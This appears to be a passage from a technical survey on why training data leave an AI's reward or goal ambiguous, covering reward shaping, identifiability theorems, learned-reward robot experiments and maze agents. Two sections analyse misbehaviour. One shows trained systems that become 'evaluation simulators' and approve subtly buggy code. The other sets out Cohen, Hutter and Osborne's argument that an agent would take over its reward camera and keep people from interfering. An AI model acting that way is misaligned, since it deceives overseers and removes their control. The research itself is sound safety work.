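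$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

All paths from the same starting state shift by the same amount, so the best path stays the best.

The junction shows what this can do to a goal. Suppose turning left leads to a room with a coin and turning right leads to an empty room. After one step in either room, the level ends. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and compare two rewards:

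- *coin* pays 10 for the step in the coin room and nothing else;
- *left* pays 9 for turning left at the junction and nothing else.

If the coin room has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of zero, shaping *coin* adds $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ to the reward for turning left and subtracts 10 from the reward for the step in the coin room, which turns *coin* into *left*. Under both rewards, turning left is worth 9 and turning right is worth nothing. An agent would therefore turn left with the same probability under either reward, and no number of visits to this junction could show which one it has.

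### What each kind of data leaves open

Besides observing behaviour, a learner can get information about a reward by having people compare pairs of outcomes or score them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats every source as a function $f$ that turns a reward into data. For example, $f$ might turn each reward into its optimal policy. The *invariance partition* of $f$ sorts all rewards into groups, with $R_1$ and $R_2$ in the same group if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$. A learner with unlimited data can find the group that contains the true reward, but it can't determine which member of the group is the true one.

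What the designers want to do with the reward is also a function, $g$. It might turn a reward into a policy to deploy. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for that purpose exactly when

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \quad\text{implies}\quad g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

The use has to be constant wherever the data are, just as the intended goal in the four-bit example had to be constant wherever the features were.

Skalse and colleagues allow a reward $R(s,a,s')$ to depend on the state the action leads to, which creates another ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. Rewards of 4 and 0 for the two rooms average 2, and so do rewards of 104 and −100, so an agent that maximises expected reward treats them alike. If an outcome has zero probability, its reward can be anything. Skalse and colleagues call a change in rewards that preserves this average *S′-redistribution*, after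 the symbol for the next state.

They work out what unlimited data from each source would leave open:

| Source of data | What stays open | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that uses every optimal action | any change that keeps the same actions optimal | yes |
| A noisy policy that favours better actions | potential shaping and S′-redistribution | yes |
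| The exact total reward of whole episodes | shaping with zero potential at the start, and rewards for moves the agent can never reach | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | shaping with equal potential at every start, and rewards for unreachable moves | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of episodes | rewards for impossible moves | yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | at least the scale of the reward and the rewards for impossible moves, and more in some environments | not always |

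A learner can infer more from noisy comparisons than from error-free ones if the noise follows a particular formula, in which a person makes more mistakes when two options are closer in value. If someone picks one option 73% of the time, the formula (at its standard setting) implies that this option's total reward is about 1 higher than the other's. Someone who never makes mistakes picks the better option every time, whether it is better by 1 or by 1,000, and so reveals only the order. Order isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain, because knowing that A is better than B and B is better than C doesn't show whether B is better than an even chance of A or C.

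The benefit disappears if people's mistakes don't follow the formula. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume unlimited data and a correct model of how the data are generated. Skalse and Abate emphasise that simple models of human choice are always somewhat wrong. For instance, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but behavioural research suggests they don't.

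Learning the model of choice along with the reward doesn't solve this. An agent that tries to maximise a reward behaves exactly like one that tries to minimise the reward's negative, so behaviour alone can't show which pair of reward and choice model is correct. Skalse and Abate report that Armstrong and Mindermann proved several impossibility results for this setting in 2018. A learner that favours pairs that are simple overall will always have degenerate solutions available.

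### The same ambiguity in a changed environment

Most sources in the table are good enough for finding an optimal policy in the environment that produced the data, but not after the corridors at the junction are swapped so that the right-hand one leads to the coin. An agent with the reward *coin* then turns right, while an agent with the reward *left* turns left and ends up in the empty room. The second agent shows goal misgeneralization, since its behaviour in training was perfect for the intended goal.

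The cancelling sum still holds for any transition probabilities if the reward depends on where the agent arrives. Shaping *coin* in that form gives a reward of 9 for any move from the junction to the coin room, by either turn, and an agent with that reward would turn right after the swap. But turning right never led to the coin room in the original environment, so the original data don't fix the reward for reaching the coin room by a right turn. The reward *left* sets it to zero and fits the data just as well.

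If a reward depends only on the state and action, the shaping term has already averaged over the old transition probabilities $T$. In an environment with new probabilities $\tilde T$, that term is off by

$$\gamma \sum_{s'} \big(T(s'|s,a) - \tilde T(s'|s,a)\big)\,\Phi(s').$$

Since $\Phi$ can be any function, this error can be large and can favour any action.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general result of this kind (Theorem 4.2). For the true reward $R_1$ and any function $L(s,a)$, some reward $R_2$ fits the data from the old environment just as well as $R_1$, but its expected value in the new environment is exactly $L(s,a)$ for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. The theorem applies to any data that S′-redistribution leaves unchanged, including every policy in the table.

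For a given state and action, the reward is a list of numbers, one for each possible next state. The old data fix the average of these numbers weighted by the old probabilities, but the new environment weights them by different probabilities. Because each set of probabilities adds up to 1, two different sets are never multiples of each other, so when one average is fixed, the other can still take any value.

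The change in probabilities can be tiny, but then the rival reward must be extreme. Suppose an action that always led to room A, where the reward is 0, now leads to room B 1% of the time. For the action to be worth 1 on average, the reward for reaching B must be 100. Capping the size of rewards therefore limits the damage from small changes, but not from large ones like the swap.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, limit rewards to values between 0 and 1 and propose measuring the harm that can result when more than one reward fits the data. They call the set of rewards that fit the *feasible set*. They say most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from this set and treat it as the true one. They recommend choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all rewards in the set.

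If *coin* and *left* were the only candidates after the swap, turning left would lose 9 under *coin*, and turning right would lose 9 under *left*. The most cautious policy would turn each way half the time, with an expected loss of 4.5 under either reward. That loss measures how little the old data help in the new environment. The method limits the worst-case loss but adds no information about which reward is true, and a loss of 4.5 may still be too much.

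More informative data must come from a second environment or a different kind of agent. Watching the same agent after the swap would distinguish the two rewards at the junction, and so would watching an agent with the same reward that cares less about the future. With $\gamma = 0.5$, turning left is worth 5 to an agent that wants the coin and still 9 to one that likes turning left, so the two would turn left with different frequencies. Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues generalizes this. If two agents share a reward but have different discount factors or transition probabilities, and the differences are varied enough, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant.

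A deadline can also let an observer separate immediate reward from later reward. Cao and colleagues consider an agent that acts for a fixed number of steps, with a reward that doesn't change over time and a final payoff that the observer knows. The observer can compare the agent's early choices with its last ones, when it looks less far ahead. This works if the agent could be in any state at the deadline and if its possible sequences of actions lead to sufficiently varied mixtures of states.

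Ruling out rewards for actions also helps. If reward can depend only on the state, a reward for turning left isn't in the hypothesis class, so the agent's preference for left must come from the rooms. The formula then gives a difference of exactly 10 between their rewards. An observer could correctly predict that the agent will turn right after the swap, although the reward for standing at the junction would remain unknown. Cao and colleagues show that, in a deterministic environment, the data determine a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when a chain of shared choices links all the states. Two states share a choice if the agent can reach either from the same place in one step. If actions have uncertain results, the agent also needs sufficiently varied actions. The behavior of an agent with only one action gives no information about its reward, even if that action could lead to any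 state. But often no state-only reward fits a policy, and if the agent does like turning left, an observer who assumes a state-only reward will misunderstand it.

### Goals about the world and goals about the signal

So far, we have assumed that the agent and the observer can both see the whole state, but in most tasks they see only part of it. Friedl and colleagues call a variable *observable* for an agent if the agent has direct access to it when making a decision, and *latent* otherwise.

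Their running example is a system that answers questions about the weather using reports from a weather station. The station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". A calm day with a working gauge and a gale with a jammed one can then produce the same report. The intended objective is to give true answers, so it must score "no wind" as right on the calm day and wrong in the gale. An objective that depends only on the report and the answer gives both cases the same score, so it can't express the intended one, however flexible the function.

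A goal can express the intended objective if it depends on the wind itself, as a hidden variable in the agent's model of the world. But a model detailed enough to include the wind will usually also include the gauge, the report, and the evaluator. The hypothesis class then also contains goals such as "give the answer that matches the gauge" and "give the answer that the evaluator will mark as true". These goals are about the signal that carries information about the world, and they agree with the goal about the world as long as the signal is accurate.

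The four-bit example can represent this too. Let the coin bit stand for "the answer is true" and the end bit for "the evaluator marks the answer as true". If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the two bits always agree there. For a learner that can express goals only in terms of the mark, the only goal that fits the training data is the wrong one, while a learner that can use both bits has four goals left, including the intended one.

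In CoinRun, the designers can rule out the rival goals by moving the coin, because the game's program tracks the coin's position and gives the reward based on it. To do the same, the designers of a question-answering system need a case in which their evaluator is wrong but their feedback is right, and no such case exists if the feedback comes from the evaluator.

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which accurately reports how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well, that reward is the number on the box and that it is the number the camera sees. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently capable agent would investigate which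 hypothesis is correct.

An agent that plans under uncertainty has a reason to test which hypothesis is correct, for example by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If it does, its reward goes to 1 while the number on the box stays the same, which is evidence that the reward depends on what the camera sees. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees and keep people from interfering.

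The argument requires that the agent can think of both hypotheses, doesn't start with a strong bias towards the box, and loses little by testing them. It also requires that the agent treats reward as evidence about what it should pursue and plans to get more of it. In many systems produced by reinforcement learning, reward only adjusts the network during training, and the finished network may pursue something that coincided with reward, as the CoinRun agent did. For such a system, it remains open which of the goals that fit its training it has acquired.

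### When the evaluator is part of the world

Friedl and colleagues analyse this problem for systems that answer questions. They call an answer *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is what the system considers most likely to be true. A football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman is honest without being truthful. If an infallible video review paid referees for each correct call, their best strategy would be to report their best guess, so rewarding truth also encourages honesty. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable system that has enough information to work out the answer.

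Real feedback comes from a fallible evaluator. The main example from Friedl and colleagues is a system that learns to predict whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if all the training labels are right, the system may learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. A system that predicts correctness reports the bug, while one that predicts the engineer's judgment approves the code. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of system an *evaluation simulator*.

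In their model, $E$ is a variable in the environment equal to the evaluator's best guess at the truth, $Y$, and the system scores 1 if its answer matches $E$ and 0 if it doesn't. A system is *robustly capable* if its policy is optimal in every condition under consideration. Two theorems cover training with and without evaluator mistakes.

**Theorem 5.1.** If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that is robustly capable in training is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator.

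A mistake is learnable if, given what the system observes, the most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose the engineer approves code with a certain kind of bug 60% of the time. Approving the code then scores 0.6 on average and reporting the bug scores 0.4, so an optimal system approves the code even though its model of the environment shows that the code is wrong. If the engineer approved such code only 40% of the time, the honest answer would score higher. The proof combines this comparison with an earlier result that a robustly capable system must have an accurate model of its environment, from which it can infer the right answer.

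**Theorem 5.2.** Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training conditions but makes some in another condition. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable systems, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

The proof defines two objectives. One gives a score of 1 to the answer most likely to be true, and the other to the answer that matches the evaluator's verdict. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so both objectives have the same optimal policies there, and the training environment is ambiguous between them. When the evaluator errs, the best answer under one objective scores zero under the other. Lemma 1, a general result about ambiguous training environments, then implies that training may produce a system that aims to match the verdict.

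In the four-bit example, the goals "truth", "verdict", "both" and "either" all fit the data when the evaluator is perfect. To narrow them down, the designers might add a hard case in which the code is wrong but the engineer approves it. That case is labelled "success", which rules out "truth" and "both". If they also add correct code that the engineer rejects, only "verdict" is left. Adding unusual levels in CoinRun taught agents to go for the coin, but adding the cases that separate the goals here rules out the intended goal, "truth", because those cases are labelled wrongly.

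Theorem 5.1 is stronger than Theorem 5.2 because it concerns every optimal system, not just a possible one, but it also needs stronger assumptions. It covers almost all environments in which the system's answer affects only its score, which excludes systems that could tamper with the evaluator, like the agent with the camera. It also requires exact optimality. If the evaluator's mistakes affect a share $\alpha$ of the questions, an honest system loses at most $\alpha$ on average, so training that tolerates a loss of $\varepsilon \ge \alpha$ may still accept an honest system. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the same arithmetic to show that a proxy can survive rare evidence against it.

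### Ways around the theorems

Theorem 5.2 requires that the evaluator fail in some condition. If people use the system only for questions that the evaluator can judge correctly, an evaluation simulator gives the same answers as an honest system and does no harm. But then they get no answers to the questions they most need help with.

Developers can also improve the evaluator, since better instruments turn latent variables into observable ones. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, whose position astronomers had to infer from the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. In the code example, developers could plant subtle bugs themselves, so that they know the right label even if the engineer would miss the bug. Labelling these cases correctly rules out "what the engineer would say". It doesn't rule out "what the developers recorded", which agrees with the truth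 for planted bugs but may not for other bugs. The theorem treats whatever produces the labels as the evaluator, so it applies again if the improved evaluator fails anywhere outside training. Each improvement moves the failures to rarer or harder questions, which may be good enough in practice.

The assumption of indifference is the one most likely to be false, because real training has an inductive bias. That bias might favour honesty, since an evaluation simulator has to model the engineer's blind spots as well as the code, and a network may not learn to model them if doing so never helps in training. But a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people believe, and may predict their opinions more easily than the truth. The theorem doesn't show which way the bias goes. It shows that developers who know nothing about the bias have no guarantee of honesty, even if their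 labels are flawless.

The impossibility result covers training strategies that depend only on the system's behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal computations, to provide feedback. An honest system and an evaluation simulator give identical answers in training, but they may compute them differently. If developers could find the parts of the network that represent whether code is correct and what the engineer would say, they could check which of the two the answer depends on. This assumes that the network represents the two separately and that people can recognise each representation. Friedl and colleagues leave *ontology mismatch*, in which the system and its developers describe the world with different variables, to later work.

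## What does restricting goals to chosen features gain and cost?

Designers can rule out many rewards in advance by allowing only those built from a few features. The usual form is a weighted sum,

$$r_w(s,a) = w_1 f_1(s,a) + \dots + w_d f_d(s,a).$$

The designers choose the $d$ features, and the learner looks for $d$ weights instead of a separate number for every state and action.

Suppose the designers choose two features for the junction with the coin room on the left, one that is 1 for the step in the coin room and another that is 1 for turning left. Both are 0 otherwise. Turning left is then worth $\gamma w_{\text{coin}} + w_{\text{left}}$ more than turning right, so an observer who watches an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ learns that

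$$0.9\,w_{\text{coin}} + w_{\text{left}} = 9.$$

The weights (10, 0) and (0, 9) both satisfy this equation, as do infinitely many others. A second agent with the same reward and $\gamma = 0.5$ adds the equation $0.5\,w_{\text{coin}} + w_{\text{left}} = 5$. Solving the two equations together gives $w_{\text{coin}} = 10$ and $w_{\text{left}} = 0$. The observer needs as many independent equations as there are weights.

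### The rank condition

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) does this count for whole environments. Cao and colleagues' condition for two agents to reveal a shared reward up to a constant is hard to check, so the paper replaces it with a condition on the rank of a matrix, which is its number of linearly independent columns.

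An agent's behaviour and value function together determine its reward. With two agents in an environment with $n$ states, there are $2n$ unknown values. Because the agents share a reward, their two formulas for it must agree for every state and action, which gives one linear equation per state-action pair. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so the rank of this system can't exceed $2n-1$. If the rank equals $2n-1$, the two agents' behaviour determines the reward up to a constant.

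In some environments, an observer can't fully determine the agents' reward, however many agents it watches. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an *exogenous* variable, one that changes on its own whatever the agent does. For example, an agent can't make it rain, so it behaves the same whether or not it gets an extra reward on rainy days.

Rolland and colleagues use a standard economic model of a firm as an example. The state consists of the firm's capital and its current productivity, and the action is its rate of investment. Productivity varies at random, and the firm can't influence it. Capital and productivity each have 20 levels, so there are 400 states. Rolland and colleagues consider two firms that differ in how much their productivity varies. The rank would have to be 799 to determine the reward up to a constant, but it is 552, so 248 of the 800 unknown values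 remain free.

Theorem 7 adds the requirement that the reward be a weighted sum of $d$ independent features. Write $T^i_a$ for the table of agent $i$'s transition probabilities under action $a$, $I$ for the identity matrix, and $f_a$ for the table of feature values under $a$. The matrix contains the following two rows of blocks for every action:

$$\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_a & I-\gamma_2 T^2_a & 0 \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_a & 0 & f_a \end{pmatrix}$$

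Any combination of columns that adds up to zero describes a change to the reward. The upper row ensures that the change leaves both agents' behaviour the same, and the lower row ensures that the features can express it. If the rank equals the number of columns, $2n+d$, only a change of zero meets both conditions, so the two agents' behaviour determines the reward exactly. If some weighted sum of the features is a nonzero constant, the rank is at most $2n+d-1$, and at that rank the reward is determined up to an additive constant.

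For the firm, the three features are its sales, its capital after depreciation and its investment. The matrix has $2 \times 400 + 3 = 803$ columns and rank 803, so watching two firms is enough. Without the features, no number of firms would be enough, because the data couldn't rule out a bonus for being in a productive year. The features exclude that bonus because no weighted sum of sales, capital and investment equals a bonus that depends on productivity alone. Rolland and colleagues confirmed numerically that their method recovers the true weights of 1, 1 and −1.

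That result is fragile, despite the full rank, if both firms discount the future equally. In the model before rounding, next period's capital is $k' = (1-\delta)k + ak$, where $\delta$ is the depreciation rate and $a$ the investment rate. This is a weighted sum of the second and third features. Potential shaping with $\Phi = k$ adds $\gamma k' - k$ to the reward without changing either firm's behaviour, and this term is also a weighted sum of those two features. With $\gamma = 0.96$, a weight of −0.04 on investment would therefore fit as well as −1 if the weight on capital changed to match. The full rank must then come from rounding capital to 20 levels. Firms with different discount factors would rule out this alternative even without the rounding.

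Some of the ambiguity the features remove was also harmless. Even without them, every reward that fits the two firms correctly predicts the behaviour of a third whose productivity varies far more. Rolland and colleagues show that this happens exactly when observing the third agent would not rule out any more rewards. The features matter more for identifying the reward itself or predicting behaviour after a different kind of change.

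### A unique answer can be wrong

Theorem 7 assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. This is stricter than requiring the intended goal to be constant wherever the features are constant, and the theorem gives the designers no way to check whether the assumption holds.

Suppose the designers at the junction include only the feature for turning left. Watching the agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ then gives $w_{\text{left}} = 9$. No other weight fits, and this one predicts the agent's behaviour perfectly until the corridors are swapped, when it fails because the agent wants the coin. If the designers had included only the coin feature, they would have found the correct weight of 10 just as easily.

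The second agent would expose the mistake, because its behaviour implies a weight of 5 rather than 9. A best-fit method may hide this conflict. Least squares, for example, would return a weight of 7.

### Missing and distracting features in learned rewards

Many reward learners use a neural network instead of a weighted sum, which lets the reward be a complicated function of its inputs. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) varied the inputs of such networks in three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

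For each task, they generated episodes by mixing an expert's actions with random ones in various proportions, and labeled the better episode in each pair using a known true reward. A network learned a reward from up to 52,326 of these comparisons. They then trained a policy on the learned reward and measured how often it succeeded at the task.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
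|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the policy trained on it than to the much better policy trained on the true reward. The fault was therefore in the reward, not in the algorithm that maximised it. Test accuracy was high despite this fault because the test episodes came from the same mixture as the training episodes. Increasing the number of comparisons of the same kind from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 5.7% to 60.3% in feeding, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% in reaching.

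*Distractor features* are inputs that have no effect on the true reward. In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the size of the action and the gap between the arm's tip and the target. The network also received the joint angles, the target's coordinates and the speed of each joint. Removing these distractors greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. In the training episodes, high joint speed was weakly correlated with high reward, so the network learned to reward speed a little. Because speed can vary over a wide range, the policy could get more learned reward by folding the arm and spinning it than by reaching for the target.

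*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning (2024)* calls such errors *reward confusion* and compares them to CoinRun. In CoinRun, the reward was correct but the agent learned the wrong goal from it, whereas in reward confusion the learned reward is wrong before any agent trains on it. A system that learns a reward and then a policy can therefore go wrong at either stage.

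Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading input was one that the true reward depends on. The network received the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth. Almost every training episode approached the mouth from the front, so a reward for always moving in the same direction fitted the comparisons well. The policy carried the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head. If the input had been the distance to the mouth, spoons 10 cm in front of the mouth and 10 cm behind it would have had the same feature value, and the training episodes from the front would have determined the reward for both.

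Tien and colleagues studied missing features by hiding some of the information that the true feeding reward depends on, including where the food was. A policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 97.3% of the time with the full information and 4.0% without it, because the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time with the same information hidden, so the robot could feed someone without observing the food. It needed the hidden information to learn from comparisons that the food mattered.

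In the scratching task, the robot must touch the itch, move the point of contact far enough and not press too hard. The network received positions and forces from which it could in principle compute whether the robot had just scratched. It still failed after Tien and colleagues enlarged it, gave it more data and error-free comparisons, and removed the distractors. Performance improved drastically when they added one input indicating whether the robot had just scratched, which only put information the network already had into a more convenient form.

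These were small networks that learned from simulated preferences, so larger reward models may do better. The networks did better on one further task, simulated running, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which they received directly. With at least 7,140 comparisons, the learned reward roughly matched the true one.

### Asking people for features

Tien and colleagues suggest asking people which features are spurious and finding ways to teach networks high-level features. How a robot should ask depends on whether it already has the right feature and only lacks evidence about how much weight to give it.

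*Robots That Know What to Ask (2026)* deals with features that a person's demonstrations don't cover well. If people consistently control a feature, it varies little between demonstrations, so a feature that varies widely may be underspecified. The person also may not care about that feature, which is a reason to ask instead of assuming. The robot says in words which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. This recovered the reward better than random requests did. *Asking Smarter Questions (2026)* also directs comparisons at underspecified features, but it assumes that the robot already has a list of candidate features, and questions about the weights of those features can't uncover one that is missing from the list.

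Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, proposed that robots ask people to teach the missing feature directly. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the same four researchers develop the method for a robot arm whose reward is a weighted sum of features. When a person pushes the arm to correct it, the robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Its confidence that those features explain the correction is

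$$\hat\beta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\|a_H\|^2 - \|a_H^*\|^2},$$

where $a_H$ is the actual push and $a_H^*$ the smallest sufficient one. If the person pushed much harder than the known features required, they were probably trying to change something else. When $\hat\beta$ falls below a threshold, the robot asks for a new feature.

The person teaches the feature with *feature traces*. To teach closeness to a laptop, they start with the arm above the laptop and move it away until the distance is comfortable. The feature's value should fall along the path, so any two points on it give a comparison. A path of 31 points, the average length in the experiments, gives 465 comparisons. A network learns a feature that fits these comparisons and whose starting values are similar across traces, as are its ending values. The robot then uses the original push to update the feature's weight.

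Bobu and colleagues tested six features and found that ten traces were enough to recover most of them, and four were enough for distance from a table or a laptop. In a simulator, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught three features that were much closer to those taught by experts than to untrained ones. Rewards learned with the taught feature added generalized better than those from a network trained on full demonstrations, which used the raw state and the features the robot already had, although the network had more data. When people taught every feature from scratch, the method still did better most of the time, but the results were less clear when novices taught.

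Spurious correlations can cause problems for the feature network, as they did for the reward networks in Tien's experiments. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to learn from the robot's positions and orientations together because the two were spuriously correlated. They report results for training on one or the other, so someone had to decide which inputs were relevant before the teaching began. The robot's test for a missing feature can also fail to detect one. If a push away from the laptop happens to change a known feature efficiently, such as height above the table, the robot will be confident in its existing features and adjust the wrong weight.

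### Letting a language model choose the features

People can often describe in a sentence what they would struggle to demonstrate. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior (2026)* describes FLEX, a system that uses a language model to edit a robot's features after a spoken or written correction. Demonstrations then determine the weights. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can make three kinds of edit:

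- It adds a feature for distance from the laptop, with code that the language model writes.
- It generalizes the feature to cover other electronic devices.
- It masks features that now seem irrelevant, such as distance from a bowl.

Adding features alone was not enough. On a 9-by-9 grid, an earlier method that could only add features scored 1.00 when a correction called for an addition but 0.59 when it called for a generalization, where 1 is optimal and 0 is the worst possible. FLEX scored consistently higher than the alternatives across experiments that included a simulated robot arm and real people's corrections. Generalizing lets the robot apply what it learned about laptops to phones it never saw in its demonstrations. Masking removes distractors like those that made the reaching arm spin.

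Giving the reward network the instruction as an extra input does not replace choosing features. *Masked IRL (2025)* uses a language model to select which parts of the state matter for an instruction. In its experiments with simulated people, networks that received the instruction without this selection still overfitted to spurious correlations.

The language model selects features using its general knowledge of what people care about, which may not fit the person in front of the robot. Someone who mentions their laptop may not care about their phone, and may care a great deal about the bowl, which they didn't mention. If the model masks the bowl, even demonstrations that carefully avoid it can't restore its weight. The robot will then fit the demonstrations with the remaining features until a person notices the error and corrects it again.

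## Which goal does a network pick when several of its features fit?

In the robot experiments, people or a language model chose the features, and demonstrations set the weights. A network that learns from pixels builds its own features, and several of them may fit the training data equally well, as position and the coin did in CoinRun. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young tried to predict which ones a network will pursue. They trained many small agents with different training histories and offered them choices that most of the agents had never faced.

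### Twelve objects in a maze

Each episode took place in a new maze on an 8-by-8 grid, which the agent saw as an image. The maze contained a goal object, either a cross, diamond, plus or ring, in black, red or blue, so there were 12 possible goals. The agent got a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. The episode ended when the agent reached the object or after 200 steps.

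If the goal object in every training maze is a red cross, an agent earns the same reward whether it learns to reach red things, crosses, red crosses or whatever object is there.

Brown and Young call an agent's sequence of training stages its *pipeline*. Each stage lasted 3 million steps and had one goal object. They trained one agent on each of the 12 objects, then trained copies of each agent further on each of the eight red and black objects, for a total of 108 agents. They later added 190 agents whose pipelines included a distractor, an object that gave no reward.

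Each test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, so there were 24 objects and 276 pairs. For each pair, they ran every agent 100 times and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

### What the agents preferred

An agent trained with one object at a time has never had to choose between two, so it could have behaved erratically. Brown and Young checked whether a single score for each object could explain an agent's choices, with

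$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}}.$$

Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much as Elo ratings score chess players. Such scores can't represent an agent that usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs of objects, then used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent rankings, but so would an agent that just steers towards whatever looks most like its training object.

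The researchers measured how much an agent valued a feature such as redness by averaging the agent's scores for all the objects with that feature. Agents usually valued shape more than colour. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and valued diamonds only weakly. Agents valued black least, which was also the colour of the walls, and those trained on black objects generalized by shape.

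The maze agents of Langosco and colleagues instead favoured colour, mostly choosing the yellow gem over the red line. So there is no general rule that networks favour shape or that they favour colour.

Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross valued crosses and still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. Across all the two-stage pipelines without distractors, agents valued a feature much more if it had been part of their first goal than if a different feature had taken its place.

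When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new goal's other feature. For example, an agent that learned to pursue a red object of another shape before training on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The learning curves suggest this happened because an agent that already goes to red things has little to gain from learning about crosses. Reward usually dropped when the goal changed, but in some pipelines it didn't, because the agent was already pursuing a feature of the new goal.

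### Training as projection

Brown and Young's model of these effects, *latent policy gradients*, describes an object by a list $\varphi$ of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and zeros elsewhere. The agent has ten hidden variables, $w$, and the value it assigns to the object is

$$v(\varphi) = \varphi \cdot S w.$$

The *saliency matrix* $S$ is a 10-by-10 table that is the same for all agents. If the object is alone in the maze, the modelled agent reaches it with probability $\sigma(v) = e^v/(1+e^v)$.

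The model simulates training by adjusting $w$ to raise this probability. It also adds a bonus for unpredictable outcomes, with weight $\tau$, which stops the value from growing forever. The gradient, which gives the direction and size of each adjustment, is

$$\nabla_w J = (1-\tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,S^{T}\varphi .$$

Everything before $S^T\varphi$ is a single number, so $w$ can move only along the direction $S^T\varphi$, and it stops when $v = 1/\tau$. The values of $w$ that satisfy $v = 1/\tau$ form a flat surface called a hyperplane, and $S^T\varphi$ is perpendicular to it. Training therefore takes $w$ to the nearest point on the hyperplane, which is called a projection:

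$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - \varphi\cdot S w}{\lVert S^{T}\varphi\rVert^2}\; S^{T}\varphi .$$

All points on the hyperplane give the training object the same value, so they fit the training data equally well. The model's inductive bias is to pick the point closest to where $w$ started. A second stage projects that point onto the hyperplane for the next goal.

A small example shows how $S$ determines which fitting goal the agent favours. Suppose red and cross are two features with saliencies 1 and 2 and no interaction between them. Let $1/\tau = 5$, and let $w$ start at (0, 0). Training on a red cross moves $w$ in the direction (1, 2) until the red cross is worth 5, at $w = (1, 2)$. Red is then worth $1 \times 1 = 1$ and cross is worth $2 \times 2 = 4$. If rings and blue are worth nothing, an agent offered a red ring and a blue cross reaches the cross 94% of the time.

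If the saliencies are swapped, red is worth 4 and cross 1, and the agent goes for the red ring instead. The training data and the goals that fit them are the same in both cases. Saliency has a squared effect here because it determines both how far $w$ moves and how much each unit of $w$ is worth.

The same arithmetic with the original saliencies gives the effects of a longer history. "Red" means an object whose only feature is its colour, and "cross" means one whose only feature is its shape.

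| Training | Value of red | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|
| red cross | 1 | 4 |
| red, then red cross | 5 | 0 |
| red cross, then red | 5 | 4 |
| red, then cross | 5 | 5 |
| cross, then red | 5 | 5 |

In the second row, a red cross is already worth 5 when the second stage starts, so the agent never learns to value crosses. Reversing the order gives a different result. In the last two rows, the goals share no feature, so the agent keeps both values and the order makes no difference. Brown and Young also found strong order effects in the real agents only when the two goals shared a feature. They compare their model to the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning in animals, which predicts that an animal that already expects food after a tone will learn little about a light that comes on with the tone.

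### Similarity as the network sees it

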